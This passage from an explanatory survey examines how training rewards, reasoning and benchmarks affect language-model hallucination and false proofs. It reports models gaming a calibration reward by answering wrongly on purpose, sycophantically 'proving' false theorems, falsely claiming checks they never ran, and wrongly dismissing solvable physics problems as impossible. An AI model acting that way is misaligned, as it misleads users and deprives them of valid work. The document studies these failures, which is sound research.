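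Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A chatbot that never hallucinated might therefore be possible but too limited to be useful.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the scoring explanation by training copies of the same model with different rewards. One copy received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Another had a two-valued reward that gave −1 for anything but a correct answer, including abstaining. Both were trained with GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question.

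If a model abstains on one attempt and answers wrongly on another, the two-valued reward gives both the same score, so training doesn't favor one over the other. The three-valued reward scores the abstention higher, so abstaining becomes more likely. When some attempts are correct, abstaining scores above the group's average only if wrong answers outnumber right ones. Repeated attempts therefore produce the same 50% threshold without anyone telling the model how confident to be.

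Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over all four. Llama had documents to consult, while Qwen answered from memory.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38% | 54% | 8% | 59% |
| Two-valued reward | 52% | 48% | 0% | 48% |
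| Three-valued reward | 44% | 19% | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23% | 61% | 16% | 73% |
| Two-valued reward | 29% | 71% | 1% | 71% |
| Three-valued reward | 19% | 13% | 69% | 41% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. They show how thoroughly the ordinary reward removes abstention, even though these models abstained fairly often beforehand. When only the reward changed, Llama gave 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 29 fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave 10 fewer correct answers, about a third of its total, and 58 fewer wrong ones. The experiment is much better evidence than a comparison between two commercial products, because the model and the training questions stayed the same.

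Qwen was still wrong on 41% of the questions it answered. That error rate is below 50%, as the threshold requires, but few people would trust a model that is wrong so often.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, using Llama with documents. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% for answering. The share of wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%, and the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 57% and then 51%. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% therefore removed about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about 1 correct one. Raising it to 75% removed about 10 more answers per 100 questions, of which around 6 would have been correct. Answers with a confidence between 50% and 75% should be correct roughly that often, so the model seems to have had a usable estimate of its own uncertainty.

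Training on demonstrations can teach caution much less precisely than the three-valued reward does. Wei and colleagues also tried relabeling questions a model can't answer with "I don't know" and training it to imitate those labels. The resulting Llama model declined 91% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training material. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

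*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *CalibraRL* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed, and adds a penalty for confident errors. It reduced calibration error by an average of 30.8% relative to other methods across two models and three sets of questions.

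### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Abstaining throws away information, since a user might want to see an answer that has a 40% chance of being right, as long as the model labels it that way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give an answer y and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. Had the model stated a confidence of 0.2 in the wrong answer, it would have lost only 0.04.

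If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real confidence in it. In theory, then, reporting confidence honestly does not reduce the model's accuracy.

Other ways of scoring confidence can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. Suppose the reward were one point for a correct answer plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found small models doing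 something similar under some rewards. The experiments counted an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model could guarantee it was wrong by abstaining and be rewarded for reporting low confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained their model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. They also separated any improvement due to the reward from any due to the extra text in which the model analyzes its own uncertainty.

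| Training and prompt | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, with analysis of uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

This is probably the clearest evidence that scoring matters more than additional reasoning. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty more than doubled the length of its responses but hardly improved its calibration on HotpotQA. Changing the reward removed about three-quarters of the calibration error, while making responses only slightly longer and lowering accuracy by about one point.

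The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. With a calibration error of 0.21, the model's confidence was still off by about 21 points, and it sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers to one question. Stating a confidence also doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers, because this model still answers every question. The stated confidence helps only if users see it and act on it, or if the product withholds answers below some confidence level.

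### Who chooses the threshold

Setting a penalty requires a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the question, the product and the user. They settle for announcing a somewhat arbitrary threshold, so that every model at least faces the same rule.

Training with a fixed penalty builds one confidence threshold into the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty, which would be impractical for a chatbot with millions of users. The paper's own method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, so a pharmacist could ask for 95% and someone writing a pub quiz could ask for 50% without changing models. In tests on models of several sizes, the method largely preserved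 general abilities and was competitive on calibration.

The scheme also gives no penalty for "I don't know", but a user who gets no answer has wasted some time. If abstaining loses s points and a wrong answer loses λ, the model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds (λ − s)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and no penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 75%. If abstaining loses half a point, the threshold falls to 62.5%. A developer that worries about losing impatient customers thus has a reason to prefer a model that answers more often, even if the developer's benchmarks penalize errors.

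It is unclear how often users would accept a model declining to answer. If people, like GPT-4o, favor the less accurate responses of the reasoning model QwQ, training on their judgments would work against a penalty for guessing. People who have just acted on a false answer may be more willing to accept a model that declines to answer.

### Errors that a penalty would not prevent

A penalty stops a model from guessing only if the model can tell that it is guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in which a familiar association overrides the facts of the question. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A model that was 95% sure of this answer would give it even at a confidence threshold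 of 90%.

In 500 everyday questions of this sort, a Gemini model chose wrongly 3.6% of the time, a GPT model 8.8%, a Claude model 16.2% and a DeepSeek model 36.4%. In another 2,925 questions, models had to tell apart two similar scientists using a decisive fact. Error rates in one version of that test ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and the models often gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues designed the questions to trigger such mistakes, so the rates don't indicate how common the mistakes are in ordinary use. The everyday questions also forced a choice between two options, so the results don't show whether the models would have abstained if they could.

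Commercial models are another reason to doubt that public benchmarks are the main obstacle. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions in August 2025, when nearly all the major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI has also rewarded models for admitting failure, which shows that a developer can choose its own training rewards without waiting for leaderboards to change. The experiments with small models support the narrower claim that the training reward strongly affects whether a model guesses. The influence of public rankings on that reward is still mostly inferred.

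## Whether reasoning changes the rate when everything else is held fixed

The three views differ first on why some models hallucinate more than others. The cause is hard to isolate because several things can change at once. When OpenAI replaced o3 with GPT-5, for example, the data, the rewards and the use of search changed along with the reasoning. The first two views attribute lower or higher rates to the reasoning. The third implies that rewards matter more, so two models trained with the same rewards would guess about equally often, whether or not they reason first.

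### What a fair test requires

A fair test changes the reasoning and nothing else. To test the effect of reasoning training, a researcher would train two copies of one model that differ only in whether they learn to reason. To test the effect of using reasoning, the researcher would take one finished model and vary whether, or for how long, it reasons. In both tests, the versions being compared must answer the same questions and be scored by the same grader. The result of one test can't stand in for the result of the other. For example, if reasoning training made a model overconfident, it might stay overconfident with its reasoning switched off, so comparing the model with reasoning on and off would not reveal the harm done by training.

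The researcher also has to measure both reasoning ability and factual reliability, because a treatment that makes a model less reliable may have improved its reasoning or may have damaged the model generally.

In their survey, Yu and colleagues turn these requirements into a criterion for a trade-off. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability that a treatment causes and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The researcher chooses two margins in advance: δ_R, the smallest gain in reasoning worth caring about, and δ_F, the smallest loss in reliability worth caring about. A trade-off exists if

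ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

Suppose both margins are 2 points. A treatment that raises reasoning ability by 6 points and lowers reliability by 3 meets the condition, but it would not if it lowered reliability by only 1. The measurements must also be precise enough to show that the condition is met. If the 3-point loss has a margin of error of 2 points, the true loss could be as small as 1, so the study has not established the trade-off.

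### A review of 58 sources

Yu and colleagues applied this criterion to 34 sources from their collection and 24 more found through further searches and citations. None met it, and none would have met it even without the requirements on margins and statistical uncertainty, so the problem lies mostly in the studies' design. For instance, when Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ with ordinary models, both the model and the amount of detail in the answers changed. Another experiment switched reasoning on and off in a fixed Qwen3 model, but the prompts and the method for selecting words also differed, and it had no separate measure of reasoning ability.

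Yu and colleagues write that failing the criterion "leaves the trade-off unresolved" and does not show that there is no harm. The criterion tests only for harm, so a study would fail it if reasoning improved reliability or if the study was too small to detect anything. The review therefore does not support developers' claims that reasoning makes models more reliable.

### Comparing training recipes

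*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, grouping the pairs by how developers trained the reasoning model. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reasoning training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
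| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Demonstrations only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both tests. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone all got worse on TriviaQA, and the five trained only to imitate demonstrations got worse on average across the two tests. So not every kind of reasoning training makes a model answer fewer factual questions correctly.

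It doesn't show that the recipe made the difference. Large developers use the full recipe for their flagship models, so those four models probably also had better data and more careful training. The counterparts are uneven too. Yao and colleagues could not run the model that DeepSeek had trained R1 from, so they used DeepSeek-V3, which had been through further training of its own. They compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with reasoning switched off, which tests the use of reasoning but not the training.

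Some of the lost accuracy may come from faults in reasoning or in reporting the answer, rather than from lost knowledge. MiMo-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45% to 16% after reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to repeat a flawed line of thought or give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. If a model reaches the right name in its reasoning but gives a different one as its answer, that is a serious fault, but the model hasn't lost the knowledge.

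The larger problem is that Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 23.8%, but R1 could also have given more wrong answers, as o3 did on PersonQA.

Hu and colleagues describe a dispute between this study and Li and Ng, who found more hallucination even in models with the full recipe. The choice of test may explain part of the dispute. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 on both of Yao's sets of short questions, but it did worse on Li and Ng's test of common falsehoods and made more unsupported claims in Chen and colleagues' test of long answers. All three results compare the same two models, so differences in training can't explain why the results disagree.

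### Switching reasoning on and off

Switching a finished model's reasoning on and off keeps its stored knowledge fixed. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, did this with two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. They used two sets of questions, most of which call for a single fact and no step-by-step work. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

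To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think," repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA still rose, from 21% without reasoning to 26%. A single "Let me think" helped less, which suggests that longer text helps by allowing the model more computation, regardless of what the words mean. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and never matched that of real reasoning.

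Most of the remaining benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts recalled in the model's trace, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. So a model trying to name a minor politician's spouse may do better after recalling the politician's party and home town.

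When the recalled facts are false, the answer is more likely to be false too. Gekhman and colleagues observed this pattern but did not insert false facts to test whether they cause false answers. Yu and colleagues point out that harder questions could produce both the false facts and the false answers.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar benefit in a larger experiment, with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the question and answer. For example, a model may know where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of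 the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known without it.

Models apparently store many facts that they recall only some of the time, and these two studies suggest that reasoning can help with those. This weakens an assumption behind much of the pessimism about recall, that a model either knows a fact or doesn't and so reasoning can't help. But neither study measures hallucination as a user would encounter it. One right answer in 100 attempts shows that the model has stored the fact, but is no use to a person who sees only one attempt. Calderon and colleagues also left abstentions out of their scores.

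*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The table gives its results on SimpleQA without reasoning and with a modest amount of reasoning. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
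| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5's result is probably the best evidence in favor of reasoning, since the model gave twice as many right answers and far fewer wrong ones with reasoning. For most of the other models, reasoning mainly changed how often they answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 42% of the questions without reasoning and 71% with it. The share of all questions it answered incorrectly rose by 19 points, although the answers it gave were about as likely to be right as before. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which attempted 81% of the questions without it and 33% with it.

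The sign of ΔF can therefore depend on the measure. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, reasoning raised GPT-5's wrong-answer share from 10% to 15% but cut its error rate on the questions it answered from 42% to 19%. A researcher applying Yu and colleagues' criterion could report either a loss of reliability or a large gain from the same responses, so there is good reason to fix both the measure and the margins in advance.

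The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. Claude Sonnet 4's prompt differed between the two settings because it included an instruction to use the whole reasoning allowance when reasoning was on. A model may also do worse with reasoning off because its developer trained it mostly with reasoning on. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts unless someone prompts or trains them to. Turning reasoning on therefore tests only the way of reasoning that a particular developer trained into the model.

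### Reasoning for longer

Users more often choose how long a model reasons than whether it reasons. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know."

Longer reasoning rarely made the models more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For GPT-5, that increase would bring the share back to about 24%, close to its level without any reasoning, although it still gave about twice as many right answers.

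To explain the increase, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. At low effort, it had abstained on 95.0% of them. Grok-3 mini, one of the few models that made fewer errors with more reasoning, abstained on 93.1% of the questions it no longer answered wrongly and answered the rest correctly. In both models, most of the change in errors came from questions switching between wrong answers and abstentions.

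It is less clear why the models' willingness to answer changes. Zhao and colleagues describe a trace in which gpt-oss-20b goes from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new information, and they suggest that the model is confirming its own first guess. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the high-effort traces are more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer actually appears after more words at high effort than at low effort.

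For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the explanation may be more mundane. At the lowest effort setting, the model used up its reasoning budget before it finished, and it abstained. With twice the budget, it finished and gave a wrong answer. Its abstentions at low effort came partly from the budget limit rather than from the caution a user would want.

When Zhao and colleagues instead used the extra computation to sample 15 separate answers and take a majority vote, wrong answers fell in all five models they tested, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of this drop also came from increased abstention. "More reasoning" can therefore mean a longer trace or more traces, and the two can move the wrong-answer share in opposite directions.

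Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what computation alone can do. If a fact follows no pattern, no amount of further processing can give the final answer more information about it than the trained model already contains. For a question with m equally likely answers, the probability of failing to answer correctly is at least

1 − (I + log 2) / log m

where I is the information the model holds about the answer. For a birthday the model never saw, I is 0 and m is 365, so the bound is about 88%. (Random guessing would actually fail 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) The theorem limits only accuracy, since the model can still abstain.

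Search removes the limit by bringing in new information. On 200 difficult research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved from 41% to 53% accuracy as it reasoned for longer, and its wrong-answer share fell from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change even when it wrote nearly 20 times as much, and its wrong-answer share rose by more than 10 points. A developer who tests the model with search and a critic who tests it without search could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

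### Worlds with known answers

Longer reasoning might help more when the model is given all the information it needs. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small artificial worlds in which a program tracks the true state of everything, so no language model has to grade the answers. In one family of tests, models read descriptions of rooms on a grid, with doors, keys, fires and floods, and answered questions about what was there or what would happen next. Other tests used chess positions and long records of commands typed into a computer. Any answer that contradicts the true state counts as a hallucination.

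On the grid, reasoning effort made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, whose error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting from none to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose slightly, from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it. Most of the increase came from causal questions, such as which squares will still be passable after the flood rises. On these, its error rate rose from 20% to 27% at the maximum setting. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to invent intermediate events, but they did not test this.

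The grid results alone would give a misleading picture, as the error rates without reasoning and at medium effort show:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4.8% → 5.0% | 7.2% → 7.7% |
| Chess | 48.3% → 0.3% | 39.7% → 19.8% |
| Computer records | 13.6% → 5.9% | 20.8% → 17.8% |

GPT-5.5 failed half the chess questions without reasoning and almost none with it, and results on causal questions improved along with the rest. Some of this gap may reflect the token limits. Liu and colleagues generally allowed 256 tokens for an answer and about 16,000 for reasoning, so a model without reasoning had little room to work anything out.

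When the right response to a question about the computer records was that the record didn't settle it, GPT-5.5 was correct 81% of the time without reasoning, 77% at medium effort and 84% at high effort. There were only about 100 such questions, so these differences amount to a few answers each way. They give little reason to think that reasoning helps a model recognize when to abstain, even where it greatly improves everything else.

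*HalluWorld* can't establish the trade-off between reasoning ability and factual reliability that Yu and colleagues looked for, because a chess miscalculation counts against both. It is better evidence that reasoning's effect depends on the task, even within one model.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

All the comparisons within a single model start after the developer has finished training it, so they can't measure the effect of reasoning training. Measuring that requires controlling the training itself. To test whether rewards favor guessing, Yu and colleagues propose training copies of one model with randomly assigned rewards, keeping the data, budget and evaluation the same, and repeating the training several times. Also varying whether the model reasons before it answers would test all three views together.

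A developer would train four versions of one pretrained model on the same questions. Two would learn to write a reasoning trace and two would learn to answer directly. Within each pair, one would get an ordinary outcome reward and the other a reward that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. The developer would then test all four on new mathematics problems to measure reasoning ability, and on short and long factual questions to measure reliability, recording right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

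If the first view is right, the copies that reason should make fewer errors under both rewards. If the second is right, they should make more errors, at least under the ordinary reward, while getting better at mathematics. If the third is right, changing the reward should matter much more than adding reasoning. The factors might also interact, so that reasoning reduces errors in a model rewarded for caution and increases them in one rewarded for guessing. Damani and colleagues came close to this design in their experiment with stated confidence. The reward mattered more than the reasoning, but they used a single small model and mainly measured calibration.

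The choice of what to hold fixed would remain contestable, because a copy that reasons writes far more text per question. If all the copies get the same questions, it uses more computation, and if they all get the same computation, it gets through fewer questions. The developer would have to run the experiment both ways. With wrong-answer shares near 40%, measuring the difference between two copies to within 2 points would take roughly 4,600 test questions, or somewhat fewer if both copies tend to fail on the same ones. The testing would cost little, but only a few companies could afford to train many copies of a leading model.

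## What reliability means on proofs, research problems and long tasks

The second dispute is whether error rates on short factual questions predict how reliable a model will be on hard problems. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Among Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in late 2025. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked the same three models to prove false mathematical statements. Grok 4 did worst, giving a bogus proof 43% of the time, compared with 33% for Gemini 3 Pro and 29% for GPT-5. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but clearly you can't infer a model's rank on one kind of test from its rank on the other.

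### Answers, arguments and reports

Suppose a user asks whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. The correct answer is no, but a model guessing at random would give it half the time. A valid argument needs evidence, such as the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, which anyone can multiply together. If the user asks instead for a proof that the number is prime, the correct response is that no such proof exists. And if the model writes that it multiplied the factors to check them, it must have done so.

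A model's final answer, its argument and its report of its own work can each be right when the others are wrong. It can reach the right answer by a faulty method, or give a sound proof and then falsely claim to have checked it on a computer. A model that makes no progress on a problem can still report that accurately. Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, which leaves the argument and the report untested. To test the report, someone has to compare what the model wrote about its work with a record of what it did.

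### Finding the step that went wrong

When a long solution fails, it is useful to find where it went wrong. In the arithmetic example from Yu and colleagues, a model wrote 29 instead of 1 for the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33, then used that and other wrong remainders in later products. For example, the remainder for 1024 × 1024 should be 1 × 1 = 1. Starting from 29 gives 29 × 29 = 841, which leaves the wrong remainder, 16, even though the multiplication is correct.

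To locate such an error, an evaluator divides the trace into steps, checks each one, and marks the first that fails. The evaluator also records whether that step rests on an unsupported premise or makes an invalid inference, because checking a premise requires going back to its source, while checking an inference requires redoing the calculation. Then the evaluator looks for later steps that used the faulty result. In this case, the final answer follows from the wrong products, so checking whether it contradicts the trace would not reveal the error.

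Correcting only the final number would leave a right answer with a wrong derivation. The 29 and every product calculated from it would remain, so the answer would no longer follow from the work above it. A student who copied the method would learn a mistake. Fixing the response requires correcting the first wrong remainder and redoing every step that depends on it.

Yu and colleagues' second example needs a different repair. The model had to decide which of three clues were enough to identify a number, 43. It showed correctly that the first clue was enough together with either of the others. It then decided that the second and third were also enough together, although both establish only that the digits differ by 1, which leaves many candidates. No later step used this mistake, but the multiple-choice option the model selected contradicted its correct findings, so both the faulty step and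 the final choice need correcting. Someone who saw only the answers would mark both responses wrong without knowing what to fix in either.

When a developer hides a model's reasoning trace, people outside the company can still inspect any recorded tool use. If the developer provides a summary of the trace, they can check only the steps it includes. Yu and colleagues mark whatever they can't see as unknown, never as free of error. This seems right, because otherwise a model would look more reliable the less its developer disclosed.

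Even with the full trace, people don't always agree on where the first error occurred. Two members of the survey's laboratory independently labeled 48 traces and agreed on its location in 41 of them (85%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for the reuse of an error. The annotators agreed completely on whether the answer contradicted the trace, but they found only four contradictions. The traces had already been divided into steps, and two strangers working from raw text would probably agree less often.

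### Proofs of false statements

Petrov and colleagues built their test from more than 600 problems set in high-school competitions in 2025. GPT-5 mini rewrote each problem as a false but plausible theorem, and a former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the results and threw out the weak ones, leaving 501. In one, the model is told to show that the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon differ by 40, when the actual difference is 44. GPT-5 mini also graded the responses by majority vote over five runs, and its grades matched human labels on 95% of those the researchers checked.

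The table shows how often four of the eleven models claimed to have proved a false theorem. The last two columns cover only problems that require a proof, split by whether the model could solve the true version.

| Model | Solved the original problem | False proofs, all statements | False proofs where it solved the original | False proofs where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 29% | 21% | 47% |
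| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 33% | 32% | 55% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 43% | 41% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49% | 70% | 57% | 71% |

GPT-5 still "proved" a fifth of the false theorems whose true versions it could solve, and it was more than twice as likely to offer a false proof when it could not solve the true version. This is worrying for anyone hoping to use models on open problems, where nobody yet knows which statements are true.

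The kind of problem mattered too. On the 318 problems that call for a proof, GPT-5 gave false proofs 38% of the time. The overall rate implies that it did so on only about 11% of the 183 problems that originally asked for a short answer. A benchmark of only short-answer problems would therefore have greatly understated how often GPT-5 gives false proofs. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave false proofs more often on the short-answer problems, at about 75%, than on the proof problems, at 67%.

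Some of these failures come from going along with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Petrov and colleagues found that a small Qwen model produced false proofs for 56% of the false statements when the request presented them as true. When they asked for a disproof instead, even this small model correctly disproved most of them. As with the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, a model may be able to detect the problem and still answer. Better prompts and extra training reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it.

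All of these models are about a year old or older. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a successor, BrokenArXiv, that uses claims from research papers instead of competition problems. Each month, a language model writes false versions of claims in recent papers, a second pass compares them with the source, and a person reviews those that remain. A response scores 0 if it claims to prove the false statement and 3 if it explicitly identifies the statement as false. Using new papers makes it less likely that a model has already seen the true result.

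A model that rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false statements. Such a test can't show whether a model wrongly rejects good problems, as one of the strongest current models has done.

### Research calculations in physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighboring field considerably longer. The answers are hard to guess and are usually numbers. With web search and code execution, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, for an average of under $3 each. No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Its solution depends partly on a play on the terms of the question.

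Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several other answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers turned out to be right. Evidently, reference answers can't be assumed correct at this level, even when specialists write them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that expert regrading exposed broken physics evaluations. A mistake that an expert and Astra both made would be harder to find, because no one would have a reason to look for it.

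The score measures only final answers. Getting a hard-to-guess number right is decent evidence of a sound method, but two errors can cancel out and still give the correct answer. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once in each setting. A result of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

The failure rate is also different from a hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5.5 missed four problems. One was the curve problem that nobody solved. In another, the model used starting data from a published paper instead of the data supplied in the question. In the third, it drew a wrong conclusion about how quickly an infinite series converges. In the fourth, it repeatedly hit its output limit and gave no valid answer, so it failed without misleading anyone.

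Without web search, Astra missed three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible to solve. This kind of caution would have earned credit on a test of false premises, but here it would have led a physicist who believed Astra to abandon two valid calculations.

GLM 5.3, a weaker model, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through the set, as the wrong remainder did on a smaller scale. This is largely why it solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without (26), although one would expect access to help.

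Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. Someone had already chosen the question and knew that it had an answer. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models reproduce and extend published physics, found that models often complete individual derivations without meeting every requirement of a research problem. Models sometimes failed because they applied a calculation where the theory does not hold. Every line of algebra may still be correct, in which case a grader who checked only the algebra would pass the work.

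### Three withdrawals in 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model on open problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

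Three in 722 is 0.4%, but this is not the model's error rate, because it counts only the failures that people had found by the next day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), written three days later, counts another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which it calls normal in frontier mathematics. Including those would raise the figure to 2.4%, and it will rise further if readers find more. It is also debatable whether to count mistakes, manuscripts or problems, since one mistake caused all three failures and the release has about two manuscripts for every problem.

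A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI chose which 722 papers to publish. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues count 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Solving even 6% of these open problems is extraordinary, but the release is incomplete evidence about hallucination because it omits what the model wrote about the other 3,600 or so.

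If the model's output reported failure each time it failed, it made very few false claims. If it instead produced wrong proofs for 1,000 of those problems and OpenAI filtered them out, 73% of its claimed results were false. The published collection could look the same in both cases. OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

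### What a proof checker guarantees

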